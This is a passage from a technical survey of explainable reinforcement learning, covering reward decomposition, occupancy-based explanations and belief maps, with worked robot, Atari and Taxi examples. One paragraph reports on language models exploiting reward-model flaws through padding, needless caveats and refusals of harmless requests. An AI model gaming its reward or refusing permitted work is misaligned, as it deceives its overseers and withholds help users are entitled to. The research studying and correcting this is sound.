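The HRA agent crashed, either by flying up out of the frame or by toppling over. The RDX for a state shortly before a crash showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. This follows from HRA's rule, under which each penalty head learns the value of minimising its own penalty. A quick crash keeps the penalties low because it ends the run.

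Finally, the researchers found an error in the learning itself. Several of the HRA agent's reward types, such as the speed penalty, can only be negative, yet some of their learned values were very large and positive. They traced this to Adam, the widely used optimiser that trained the networks. Adam adapts its step size, which early in training can push a value slightly above zero. The learning rule then uses that value as a target for other values, and the error grows.

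The tool's own makers made these observations on one simulator, without exact values to check against. The positive values for penalties are the most secure of the three findings because a penalty can only subtract reward, so the sign alone proves that the values are wrong. The same check would work for any component that only adds or only subtracts reward, but an engineer who saw only the total Q-value could not use it.

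### Components that designers write

An RDX needs a reward that is already split into components, and designers often write rewards as a sum of separate terms. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) bases the components on visible properties of objects. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to pick coloured cubes from a table that also holds bowls. A cube earns 1 for shape and a bowl 0, and each object also earns between 0 and 1 for colour, depending on its place in the rainbow. In a second task, a drone looks for landing spots that are flat and not grey.

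The agent chooses a pixel in an overhead image of the scene, and the robot then carries out the whole grasp or landing at that spot. Lu and colleagues avoided smaller actions because they make explanations ambiguous. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, "move left" could be the start of a grasp for any of them. For each reward component, a neural network outputs a Q-value for each pixel, and all the networks learn from the same next action, as in drQ. The arm chose correctly about 91% of the time over ten runs, compared with 88% for an agent that learned from the summed reward, so splitting the reward did not seem to hurt performance.

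In one example, the agent picks a blue cube with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape over a red cube with 0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape. The RDX is +0.54 for colour and −0.229 for shape, which the sentence template would turn into a claim that the agent chose the blue cube for its colour and not its shape. But both objects are cubes and earn the same shape reward, so the shape difference must come from something else, such as the chance of a failed grip, later picks or estimation error, and these can't be told apart from a bar labelled "shape".

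Lu and colleagues also gave such values to ChatGPT so that users could ask questions in ordinary language. Their printed prompt contains two arithmetic errors. It gives the shape entry above as −0.279, and in a comparison with another blue cube it gives −0.09 where the component values imply +0.09. With the wrong sign, both entries in that second comparison count against the cube the agent chose, so the explanation contradicts the choice. The entries of an RDX must add up to the difference in total value, so an automatic check of that sum would have caught both errors before the values went to ChatGPT.

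Aviation also has obvious reward terms. In *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hermans (2021) trained an agent to resolve conflicts between two aircraft and used reward decomposition to monitor what it had learned. *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* uses reward decomposition to explain the decisions of air combat agents in various tactical situations.

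A more recent air traffic application has a reward suited to this kind of explanation but does not yet use it that way. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2025, posted online in 2026), Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque trained an agent to steer one aircraft across a 40-by-40 nautical mile grid, around a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles. The agent turns left by 5 degrees, turns right by 5 degrees or keeps its heading. It loses 2 points whenever it moves away from the target, 50 for touching the edge of the grid and 200 for entering the no-fly zone, and it gains up to 200 for leaving the grid near the target.

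Each of these terms could be a bar in an RDX, but the agent learns one Q-value from their sum. Mehmeti and colleagues instead explain its choices with saliency charts, which show how strongly the highest Q-value responds to each input. Near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates have the longest bars, which they interpret as a focus on safety. But the zone stays in the middle of the grid, so those inputs probably never changed during training, and the network's sensitivity to them is hard to interpret. With a separate Q-value for the 200-point penalty, a controller could see how much each heading adds to the expected penalty for entering the zone. Mehmeti and colleagues list reward decomposition among their planned improvements.

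### Components that a language model writes

When the reward exists only as program code, a language model can split it into components. In *TalkToAgent*, one language model works out what kind of explanation a user's question calls for. If the question is about expected outcomes, a second model splits the reward code into named components. If the new code crashes, another model suggests a fix and the system tries again.

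The system needs no new training. It runs a simulator forwards from the current state and records how much of each reward component arrives at each step, instead of learning component values. It can therefore explain an agent whose designer never split the reward. However, it needs a simulator, and it follows only the most probable future, which for the delivery robot would again leave out the ditch.

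The test case is an industrial control problem with four connected water tanks and two pumps. The agent has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels, and the reward penalises each tank's squared error and any abrupt change to the pumps. When asked about one moment in the run, the system reported that the agent would first reduce the error in the second tank and then reduce both together.

The best language model the researchers tried chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. This figure measures how well the system understands questions, but the researchers did not measure how often it splits a reward correctly. The water-tank reward is an easy case because it is already a sum of three squared terms. Checking that the new components add up to the old reward would catch some mistakes, but a badly chosen or badly named split could still pass.

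### Components learned from data

Sometimes the reward function's code is unavailable, and the agent receives only a total reward. Several groups have tried to recover components from these totals, which requires a rule for comparing possible splits. Grimm and Singh, in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019), require each learned component to be non-trivial, meaning an agent can collect it, and independent, meaning an agent pursuing one component collects little of the others.

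Lin, Yang and colleagues point out in *RD2* (2020) that Grimm and Singh's method works only if the environment can be reset to any state. They instead judge a split by which features of the state each component depends on, not by what policies do. In their example, an agent gains 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for colliding with a moving monster. Predicting the treasure reward requires only the positions of the agent and the treasure, and predicting the monster penalty requires only those of the agent and the monster. By their rule, each component of a good split depends on as few features as possible, including some that the others don't depend on.

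To find such a split, RD2 learns one mask per component. The mask $m_i(s)$ gives each feature $l$ of the state a weight between 0 and 1, and a small network $g_i$ predicts component $i$ from the masked features $\hat{s}_i$ and the action. For $K$ components, training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{sum}}=\Big(r-\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i(\hat{s}_i,a)\Big)^2 \qquad L_{\text{mini}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sum_{l} m_{i,l}(s)$$

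$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{i\neq j}\log\sum_{l}\max\big(0,\;m_{i,l}(s)-m_{j,l}(s)\big)$$

The first loss makes the components add up to the real reward $r$, the second keeps the masks small, and the third favors masks that use features another mask doesn't. Lin and colleagues also tried another version of the third loss that makes one component hard to predict from another's features.

In the treasure game, RD2 recovered both intended reward components from the total reward alone, with the right features in each mask. It also distinguished two situations that both give a total reward of 0. It predicted component rewards of 1.92 and −1.84 when the agent found the treasure and hit the monster at the same time, and 0.11 and −0.15 when nothing happened.

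Its splits of Atari rewards were less clean. In UpNDown, a driving game that gives 2 points for jumping on a car and 3 for hitting a flag, one component predicted 1.98 for a car and the other predicted 0.03. In Gopher, where a farmer earns 0.8 for catching a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, one component predicted about 0.6 for a catch and the hole-filling component predicted about 0.2, roughly a quarter of the total. The components also have no names, so a person has to work out from examples what each one represents.

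Lin and colleagues mainly wanted faster learning. They trained a Q-network for each component, using drQ's rule for the next action. Their agents learned considerably faster than Rainbow, a strong variant of DQN, and than the method of *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which also learns how to split the reward. Each curve averaged three runs. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called the method "dynamics-blind" because it doesn't account for how the agent gets from one state to another. If two rewards depend on separate features but always arrive together, separate bars would suggest a choice that the agent never has. Another reviewer asked how the method handles more than two components, or more components than sources of reward.

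Lu had left automatic splitting for future work in the robotics paper, and took it up with some of the same colleagues in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts with a problem in ordinary reward decomposition. They trained an agent on Gopher with known reward components, and a saliency map for the value of the hole-filling reward highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because the agent has earned a reward, so the map highlighted an effect of the reward rather than its cause. When they also trained the network to predict each immediate reward, the saliency maps of these predictions highlighted more relevant areas, though not precise ones, and the agent's game score fell by 7.62%.

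They then trained each mask, much as in RD2, to keep enough information to predict its component, keep little else, and overlap little with the other masks. They added a training step that alters irrelevant parts of the image, such as the scoreboard, and penalises the network if its internal representation changes. One version, R-Mask, learns the components from the total reward. The other, Q-Mask, is given the components, and each component's Q-function receives only its own masked state. In both Atari games they tried, R-Mask scored higher than Q-Mask, and in Gopher its masks looked more distinct and picked out more relevant objects. In the small treasure game, Q-Mask's masks were closer to the correct ones.

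To check whether the masks captured what mattered to the agent, Lu and colleagues measured how often it chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. With R-Mask, it did so 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the training terms for small and separate masks, the rates were 80% in Gopher and 88% in Ms. Pac-Man. So in Ms. Pac-Man, the smaller, more separate masks hid information that affected about a third of the agent's choices. This is probably because the game's rewards depend on each other. Ms. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, and the researchers acknowledge that this dependence makes the predicted components less accurate. They also measured the overlap between masks, but they describe a high score as good in the table's caption and a low score as good in the text, so little can be concluded from that measure.

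A related approach splits the reward that shapes a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores each response as a stand-in for human judgement, and the language model may learn to exploit its flaws, for example by writing longer answers than necessary. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, reconstruct this score by comparing the language model's responses before and after training. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active features at a time, to write the score as a sum of feature contributions. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. Given examples of exploitative answers, the method found features for padding, needless caveats and stock refusals, and retraining the model with a penalty on such features cut its refusals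 of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. These contributions look like the bars of a decomposed reward, but they are not Q-values, because they score one finished response and do not predict future reward. Beigi and colleagues also note that many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, so their reconstruction may differ from the reward the developers used.

### One reward, many splits

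A similar problem affects every method in this section. The agent's behaviour depends only on the total reward, and there are infinitely many ways to split that total into components. Lin and colleagues list some obviously useless ones, such as splitting $r$ into two halves, into $r$ and 0, or into $r+f$ and $-f$ for any function $f$.

Some alternatives are more sensible. Suppose the delivery robot belongs to a contractor who receives 10 for every finished run, including those that end in the ditch, and pays 30 for a wreck. The robot still gets +10 at Depot and −20 at Ditch, so its behaviour does not change. A third option separates positive rewards from negative ones. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such a split, which some algorithms need because they take the logarithm of values, and logarithms exist only for positive numbers.

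| Split of the same reward | RDX for road over bridge | MSX |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, fuel, damage | +0.9, −0.9, +3.6 | damage, despite fuel |
| Finished run, fuel, wreck charge | −0.9, −0.9, +5.4 | wreck charge, despite finished run |
| Gains, losses | +0.9, +2.7 | empty, since the road is better on both |

Each row adds up to 3.6. The 10 points at the end of a run count for the road in the first row and against it in the second, because the bridge always ends the run a step sooner. The second row's two disadvantages are the same size, and the MSX includes only one, chosen alphabetically. The third row has no trade-off.

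Moving reward between components can produce any bars with the same total. Adding $f$ to one component and subtracting it from another shifts the first bar by $\sum_x [M^{\pi}(s,a_1,x)-M^{\pi}(s,a_2,x)]\,f(x)$ and the second by the opposite amount. If the two actions differ in their expected visits to at least one state, $f$ can be chosen to give this shift any value.

One reply is that some splits are better than others, for reasons we can state. RD2's rule excludes all of Lin and colleagues' examples of useless splits, because the components in those splits either use features they don't need or have no features of their own. The rule helps when different rewards depend on different parts of the state. It doesn't help with the robot, because all of its rewards depend on a single feature, its location, so no split can give each component a feature that the others lack.

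Another reply is that reward decomposition faithfully represents the agent's decision model, as Septon and colleagues argued. That is not true of TalkToAgent, which splits the reward after training. A drQ agent does use the separate values in its calculation, but if those values were exact, it would behave identically under all three splits in the table, so no particular set of them is the reason for what it did.

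The explanations in the first two rows are both correct, because the road is more likely to end in a delivery and also takes longer to finish a run. The two splits explain the choice using different quantities, which a designer picks by naming the components. On this view, an RDX shows how a choice trades off those quantities, and it is informative only to the extent that they are meaningful to the reader. The reader therefore needs to know exactly when the agent receives each component, since a label such as "delivery" or "finished run" is easy to misread. The expected visits to Depot and to the ditch, by contrast, are the same in all three rows.

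## Explaining a choice by the states it leads to

Expected visits do not depend on how a designer splits the reward, so an explanation can report them directly. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) does this for two systems that recommend actions. One advised computer science students at the University of Waterloo on which courses to take, and the other decided when to prompt people with dementia as they washed their hands. The values in such systems mostly reflect how much the designer prefers one outcome to another, so a value of 162 means little to a student or a nurse. Khan and colleagues instead told the user how often an action would lead to states with high or low rewards.

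### Computing the visits

These systems do not learn by trial and error. The designer supplies the whole MDP, including the transition probabilities, which for the course adviser came from the records of 14,000 students. A planning algorithm then computes the best policy. Given that policy $\pi$, the discounted occupancy of each state $s'$ from a starting state $s_0$ satisfies

$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s',s_0) + \gamma\sum_{s}\Pr(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\lambda(s)$$

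where $\delta(s',s_0)$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. A state's occupancy is therefore γ times the occupancies of the states that lead to it, each multiplied by the probability of the step, plus 1 for the start. This convention counts the present state. If the delivery robot takes the bridge, for example, B has an occupancy of 0.9 and the ditch has 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162. When the agent can return to a state, the occupancies depend on each other, and the program has to solve one linear equation per state. In the worst case, the work grows with the cube of the number of states.

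The course-advising MDP has 117.4 million states, so Khan and colleagues rely on its factored structure, in which each state consists of the values of several variables, such as the number of electives completed. They call a set of states that share some of these values a scenario. An explanation requires only one occupancy for each value that each reward component can take, or 4 numbers for the course adviser and 19 for the handwashing system. Using a data structure that merges states with identical values, they generated an explanation in about 1 second for course advising and 4 seconds for handwashing on a laptop of the time, not counting the time to compute the best policy and second-best action.

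The program then puts each number into one of three sentence templates. If the recommended action leads to a scenario at least twice as often as any other action does, the program gives the frequency and adds that it is higher than for any other action. If the frequency is the highest by a smaller margin, the program describes it as "as high as any other action". Otherwise, it gives the frequency alone. The first two templates also have versions for the lowest frequency.

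In one handwashing example, the best action is to do nothing for now. The explanation is that this action is likely to lead to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times, which is higher than for any other action, and to a state with no prompt about 12.71 times, which is as high as for any other action. The second number is hard to interpret because it is discounted. With γ at 0.95 and 100 steps, the occupancies of all states add up to about 19.9, so 12.71 means that the system is expected to give no prompt for about 64% of the discounted time. Saulières places this method among those that report the probability of reaching a state. That is accurate when the agent can visit the state only once and there is no discounting, but 12.71 cannot be a probability.

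### Choosing which visits to report

An action can lead to a good scenario more often than any other action and still not be the best choice. Khan and colleagues therefore call an explanation sufficient only if the frequencies it lists are enough to prove that the action is the best one, and minimal if it lists as few as possible. Their minimal sufficient explanation came ten years before the MSX of Juozapaitis and colleagues, and it works differently. Let $r_i$ be the reward in scenario $i$, and let $\underline{r}_i$ be the lowest value that this reward component can take. An explanation that lists the set of scenarios $E$ is worth

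$$V_E=\sum_{i\in E}\lambda_i\,r_i+\sum_{j\notin E}\lambda_j\,\underline{r}_j$$

The formula uses the worst possible reward for every scenario the explanation leaves out. The explanation is sufficient if $V_E$ still exceeds the Q-value of every other action. Khan, Poupart and Black describe the selection most clearly, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*. Adding scenario $i$ raises $V_E$ by its gain, $\lambda_i(r_i-\underline{r}_i)$, so the program sorts the scenarios by gain and adds them in order until the explanation is sufficient. The pseudocode in Khan's doctoral thesis reverses the stopping test, so that the loop ends when $V_E$ is below the next best value, but the thesis's prose gives the correct test.

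Poupart's slides *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2010) include an example in which a student earns a reward of 100 for completing six courses and another 100 for covering three subject areas.

| Scenario | Reward | Frequency, best action | Frequency, second-best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six courses completed | 100 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Three areas covered | 100 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
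| Total value | | 162 | 93 |

The student needs only a one-sentence explanation, that the action is likely to lead to three covered areas about 0.95 times. That scenario contributes 95 to the total and every other term contributes at least 0, so the total cannot fall to 93.

This proves that the action is best, but it leaves out the main difference between the two actions. The best action scores 42 points higher than the second-best action on courses and only 27 points higher on areas. It also leads to six completed courses more than twice as often, so if no third action comes closer, that scenario would have qualified for the strongest template. An RDX for the same two actions would put courses first. Khan's rule ranks each scenario by how much it adds to the best action's value, and uses the second-best action only to decide when to stop.

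The rule also cannot include the worst outcome that an action avoids. For the lowest value of a reward component, $r_i$ equals $\underline{r}_i$, so the gain is zero however rarely the action leads there. The program never has to list such a scenario, because $V_E$ already equals the action's full value once every scenario with a positive gain is on the list. Khan and colleagues suggest that their explanations implicitly show when an action avoids a dead end, since a dead end would be a low-reward scenario that the best action rarely reaches. But if the dead end has the lowest reward, an explanation can show this only indirectly, by giving a high frequency for states outside it.

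Suppose the delivery robot's reward has separate components for delivery, fuel and damage. For the road, the rule selects "no damage", with a frequency of 3.44, and "delivered", with 0.73. These bring $V_E$ to 3.85, which is above the bridge's 2.34. The road's frequencies are higher than the bridge's, which are 2.55 and 0.65, but by less than a factor of two. The explanation would therefore use the phrase "as high as any other action" for both components, which suggests a tie, and it would not mention the ditch. The rule would do worse if the reward were a single number per state. It would treat every state left off the list as if it carried a penalty of 20, like the ditch, and would need to list all four states on the road to justify the choice.

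The explanations were short. For the course adviser, 134 of 182 starting situations needed one scenario and the other 48 needed two. For handwashing, 382 random starting states needed between two and six of the 19 possible scenarios. Explanations tend to be longer when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. In the course adviser, the second-best action had on average 46% of the best action's value where one scenario was enough, and 81% where two were needed.

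Khan and colleagues also prove that rescaling the rewards, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the explanation. Adding $c$ to every reward component raises $V_E$ and the value of every action by the same amount. This assumes that every plan lasts equally long. The robot's runs differ in length, so taking 5 points off every reward would make the shorter bridge the better choice.

Khan and colleagues extended the system to fill in the same templates for the action the user prefers, because students in their user study kept asking why one choice was better than another. In the course example, the student would then see 0.95 beside 0.68 for areas, but still nothing about courses.

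### Learning the visits along with the values

Khan's recurrence needs the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent usually does not have. Khan and colleagues left this case for future work. The belief maps of Yau and colleagues address it by learning the occupancies from the same experience as the Q-values. After each step from state $s$ to $s'$, with action $a$ and reward $r$, the agent makes two updates:

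$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^{+})\right]$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^{+})\right]$$

In both, $a^{+}$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$. $Q(s,a)$ is a single number, while $H(s,a)$ is a table, called the belief map, with an entry for every state-action pair. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table of the same size with a 1 at the pair the agent has just visited and 0 everywhere else. The agent never uses $H$ to choose an action, so keeping a belief map does not change its behaviour.

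The belief map's update is the drQ rule applied to an imaginary reward. Each entry of the map is a component Q-value for a reward of 1 that the agent receives whenever it visits one particular state-action pair. Near-ties between actions can therefore make a belief map unstable, just as they do drQ's components.

The main result about belief maps is a consistency theorem. Let $R$ be a table of the reward for each pair, and write $H(s,a)\cdot R$ for the sum, over all pairs, of the map's entry times the reward. The theorem is that $Q(s,a)=H(s,a)\cdot R$ for every pair $(s,a)$, at every moment of learning. The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the two sides are equal at first. Suppose they are equal just before some update. The update changes only one pair, and for that pair,

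$$\begin{aligned}H_{\text{new}}(s,a)\cdot R&=(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)\cdot R+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R+\gamma\,H(s',a^{+})\cdot R\right]\\&=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^{+})\right]\\&=Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the assumption twice, along with the fact that $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R$ is the reward for the current pair. If $s'$ ends the run, the terms with γ disappear from both updates. The printed proof for Q-learning mistakenly omits γ from one line. The theorem holds with γ in place, and the supplement's proof for double Q-learning, a variant that keeps two Q-tables, includes it.

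The theorem covers the whole of learning, including the early stages when the Q-values are badly wrong. The robot's rewards depend on where it arrives, so its map should count arrivals, and the same proof works with that change. Suppose that α is 0.5, that the first crossing of the bridge succeeds, and that the second ends in the ditch. Each time the robot drives from S onto the bridge, it updates its value and its map for that move:

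| Update at S | Q-value of the bridge | Map: B | Map: Depot | Map: Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second crossing | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Third crossing | −3.125 | 0.875 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

In every row, multiplying the map by the rewards (−1, +10 and −20) gives the Q-value exactly, but none of the rows is a good forecast. After the second crossing ends in the ditch, the map at S still has no ditch in it, because the robot has updated only its value for B. The Q-value and the map at S both change on the third crossing. The map therefore explains the value the robot is actually using, even when that value is wrong.

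The proof relies on three conditions. The first is that both tables start at zero, although a different start does only temporary harm. Let $D(s,a)$ be the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and $H(s,a)\cdot R$. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$D(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,D(s,a)+\alpha\gamma\,D(s',a^{+})$$

This is a Q-learning update with no reward, so if γ is below 1 and the agent keeps updating every pair, the gap shrinks to zero. Starting the Q-values high to encourage exploration would therefore make the maps misleading early in training but not at the end.

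The second condition is that the agent stores its values in a table, so that updating one state-action pair doesn't change the others. The third is that the state and action determine the reward, which is why the robot's map has to count arrivals instead of state-action pairs.

### What Q-values alone cannot reveal

Yau and colleagues also argue that the agent has to collect this information during training. In their abstract, they say general post hoc explanations of this kind are impossible in traditional reinforcement learning. They support this with a theorem about value ambiguity, which they prove by counterexample, using a small chain MDP with more than one optimal policy.

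A chain of this kind might start at state A, where the only action leads to B. At B, the agent can go to C or D, and either move earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. With γ at 0.9, the Q-value at A is 0.9 and both Q-values at B are 1. These values are the same whether the agent always goes to C, always goes to D, or tosses a coin. The expected discounted visits to C from A could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.9, and the Q-values alone are not enough to work out the number.

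A NeurIPS reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper read the theorem as a single counterexample, which shows that recovery is not always possible but not that it is never possible. The reviewer is right, but the problem also arises without ties. The dangerous bridge and the steep one both have a Q-value of 2.6, so the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from the Q-values even when there is a unique best action.

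The theorem does not rule out a post hoc method that uses more than the Q-values. Given the policy and the transition probabilities, Khan's recurrence has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so anyone can calculate the occupancies after training. In the chain above, knowing that the agent always goes to C is enough to determine them. A simulator also works, as in *TalkToAgent*.

Explanations can also be computed without a simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* treats a finished policy as a black box and learns its expected future outcomes from recorded steps in the environment, including the outcomes of actions that the policy would reject. It does this rather than simulate with a learned model of the environment, because small errors in such a model add up over a long rollout. So the claim in the abstract of Yau and colleagues is too strong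 if "post hoc" means any explanation computed after training.

The agent's network may also contain information that its values do not. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The agent has no explicit model of the game. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Altering the internal plan also changed what the agent did, which suggests that the agent uses the plan. Other agents' plans may be harder to read, because this agent's network runs several rounds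 of computation per move, which probably makes planning easier to learn.

The policy and a perfect model together cannot show the future on which a mistaken agent bases its values. If the robot learned only from a fixed set of recorded trips in which nobody slid off the bridge, it would value the bridge at −1 + 9 = 8, above the road's 6.2, and take it.

| State | Robot's belief map for the bridge | What really happens |
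|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 |
| Depot | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Ditch | 0 | 0.18 |

An operator who watches rollouts would see the robot slide into the ditch on one trip in five, and might conclude that the penalty for damage is too low. The belief map shows that the robot's learned predictions leave out the ditch entirely. Raising the penalty would change nothing, because the recorded trips never include the ditch. The robot needs data from trips that went wrong. The 0.9 and the 0 cannot be computed from the policy and the true transition probabilities alone, because they depend on what the robot experienced in training. They have to be recorded during training or recovered from the training data afterward.

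### Blackjack, Cartpole and Taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard test problems. In Blackjack, the agent can "hit" to draw another card or "stick" to stop, and it tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. In the usual version, the state consists of the agent's total, the dealer's face-up card, and whether the agent has an ace that can count as 11. The map for hitting therefore shows the totals the agent expects to hold later in the hand. A reviewer asked why the dealer's hand never changes in the maps. This is probably because the state doesn't include the dealer's other cards.

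The map for sticking is far less useful. Sticking ends the hand, so the update puts a 1 on the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, whether the agent holds 12 or 20. Whether sticking is a good idea depends on the chance of winning, which appears only in the reward. Blackjack also breaks the theorem's third condition, because sticking on 18 wins some hands and loses others. The map times the average reward should approach the Q-value after enough training, but the two need not match at every step.

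Yau and colleagues also included a badly trained Blackjack agent, which is a better test than a good one because a well-trained agent's belief map should match what rollouts would show anyway. The same reviewer had asked what belief maps offer beyond simulating the agent and recording where it goes, which is easy to do. The researchers replied with a case in which the agent's expectations differ from what the environment would do. The reviewer agreed that the map exposed the difference, but objected that the case was engineered and that the paper needed evidence of the problem in realistic settings. The meta-review made the same two complaints, that the paper did not state this assumption early enough and did not show that it holds in the real world.

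In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Here the belief maps did not match the rollouts. If the agent stores its values in a table, the theorem guarantees that the map agrees with the Q-values, so a mismatch indicates that the Q-values are based on incorrect expectations about future states. If the agent uses neural networks, the map may instead be a poor estimate. Yau and colleagues tried both kinds of agent, and the DQN agent's maps were fuzzier, so poor estimation remains a possible explanation for that agent.

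Cartpole is also a weak test of consistency. The usual version gives a reward of 1 for every step, so the map times the reward is the sum of the map's entries. A map could put every visit in the wrong place and still give the right Q-value if its total is right. The check can catch more errors when rewards vary more between states.

In Taxi, the agent drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off at a destination. This is the easiest case to read because the map can appear as coloured squares on the grid. Saulières reproduces one episode, in which darker colours mark the positions the agent is more confident of reaching. That reading depends on the discount factor, which the paper gives as 1 in its main text and 0.9 in its supplement. With a discount factor of 1, a square the taxi is sure to cross once has a weight of 1 however far away it is, so a pale colour indicates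 doubt. With 0.9, a square the taxi is sure to reach in ten steps has a weight of only 0.35. Moves in the usual version of Taxi always succeed, so most of the fading would then show distance.

Yau and colleagues reported that the Taxi maps revealed a bias in the DQN agent, but the reviewer could not find it in the figure. Another reviewer objected that nothing in the experiments could prove a reading of the maps wrong. This reviewer suggested either building an agent with known intentions and comparing them with its maps, or using a map to predict how to change the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues later ran a test of the second kind on the Sokoban agent. A simple version of the first test could be run on belief maps, following the example of the faulty robot above, by removing a known kind of event from the training data and checking whether it is also missing from the maps.

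### Subtracting one map from another

A belief map for a single action often shows too much. Both of the robot's routes lead to Depot, so Depot is prominent on both maps and does not help to explain the choice. Yau and colleagues therefore subtract the map of the second-best action from the map of the best one:

$$G(s)=H(s,a_1)-H(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry marks a place that the agent expects to visit more, or sooner, if it takes its preferred action. The table below shows the difference map for the road over the bridge when the robot is at S and arrivals are counted. The last two columns add the reward, which the map does not include.

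| State | Difference map | Reward | Difference × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| R2 | +0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| B | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Depot | +0.09 | +10 | +0.9 |
| Ditch | −0.18 | −20 | +3.6 |

The last column adds up to 3.6, the difference between the two Q-values, and grouping its rows by type of reward gives the RDX.

The difference map on its own is easy to misread. Its largest entries, for R1, B and R2, show only that the road action uses the road and the bridge action uses the bridge. On a coloured map, the ditch's −0.18 would be one of the faintest squares, although the ditch accounts for as much value as the whole gap between the two actions. Multiplying each entry by its reward would fix this, but the map would then depend on the reward again, and it would hide places that have no reward but that a person may care about, such as a street outside a school.

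Subtracting expected visits works better than subtracting lists of places. van der Waa and colleagues take the agent's simulated path and remove every step that also occurs on the foil's path. For the robot, this leaves R1 and R2 but removes the arrival at Depot, because both paths include it. The difference map keeps a small positive entry for Depot, because the robot is more likely to reach it by road.

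The second-best action is a convenient foil because the program can find it without asking the user, but the user may have a different action in mind. The subtraction works for any pair of actions, so the program can use that one instead. A more serious limitation, which the RDX shares, is that the comparison changes only the first action, and the agent follows the same policy afterwards. If a taxi turns left instead of right, its policy may bring it straight back, and the difference map will show a short detour. A passenger who wonders why the taxi did not take the motorway needs a comparison of two whole policies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) makes this kind of comparison between an agent's occupancies before and after its policy changes.

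### Larger problems

A belief map has an entry for every state-action pair, and the agent keeps one map for each pair, so memory grows with the square of the number of pairs. The usual version of Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values and 9 million map entries. The course-advising MDP would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Khan and colleagues could handle that MDP because they compute occupancies for one starting state at a time, and only for a few scenarios. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper raised the issue of memory use and noted that the paper only outlines a way to deal with large state spaces and does not try it.

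Each entry of the map is updated separately, since the entries share only the choice of $a^{+}$. An engineer can therefore keep only the entries of interest, each of which needs one extra Q-table. The consistency theorem still holds if the engineer keeps every pair that has a non-zero reward, because the others contribute nothing to the sum. This saves a lot of memory when rewards are rare, but none in Taxi, where every move has a non-zero reward, usually −1.

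When there are too many states for a table, a second neural network can learn the maps alongside the Q-network, but the theorem no longer holds. Networks start from random values instead of zeros. The effect of a bad start wears off in a table, but a network also changes its output for many states whenever it learns about one. This breaks the step in the proof that leaves every other pair unchanged, and each network makes its own errors. The map is then a separate estimate of the agent's future and may be wrong where the Q-values are right.

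An engineer can check the map by multiplying it by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value in each state. A large gap is a good reason to distrust the map, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the map is right, particularly when most states have similar rewards, as in Cartpole. Testing whether the map has the right states as well as the right total requires comparing it with rollouts. If they differ, the engineer still can't tell whether the map is wrong or the agent mispredicts its own future.

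## Predicting named features and when they occur

An engineer can shrink a belief map by keeping only the entries of interest, but must be able to list the states first. A robot with a camera will probably never see exactly the same image twice, so a forecast of its visits to any one image is useless. A forecast of features, which are things that many states have in common, such as a delivery or a stretch of driving, is more useful. An agent can learn to predict its future total of a feature the same way it learns to predict its future reward.

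### From states to features

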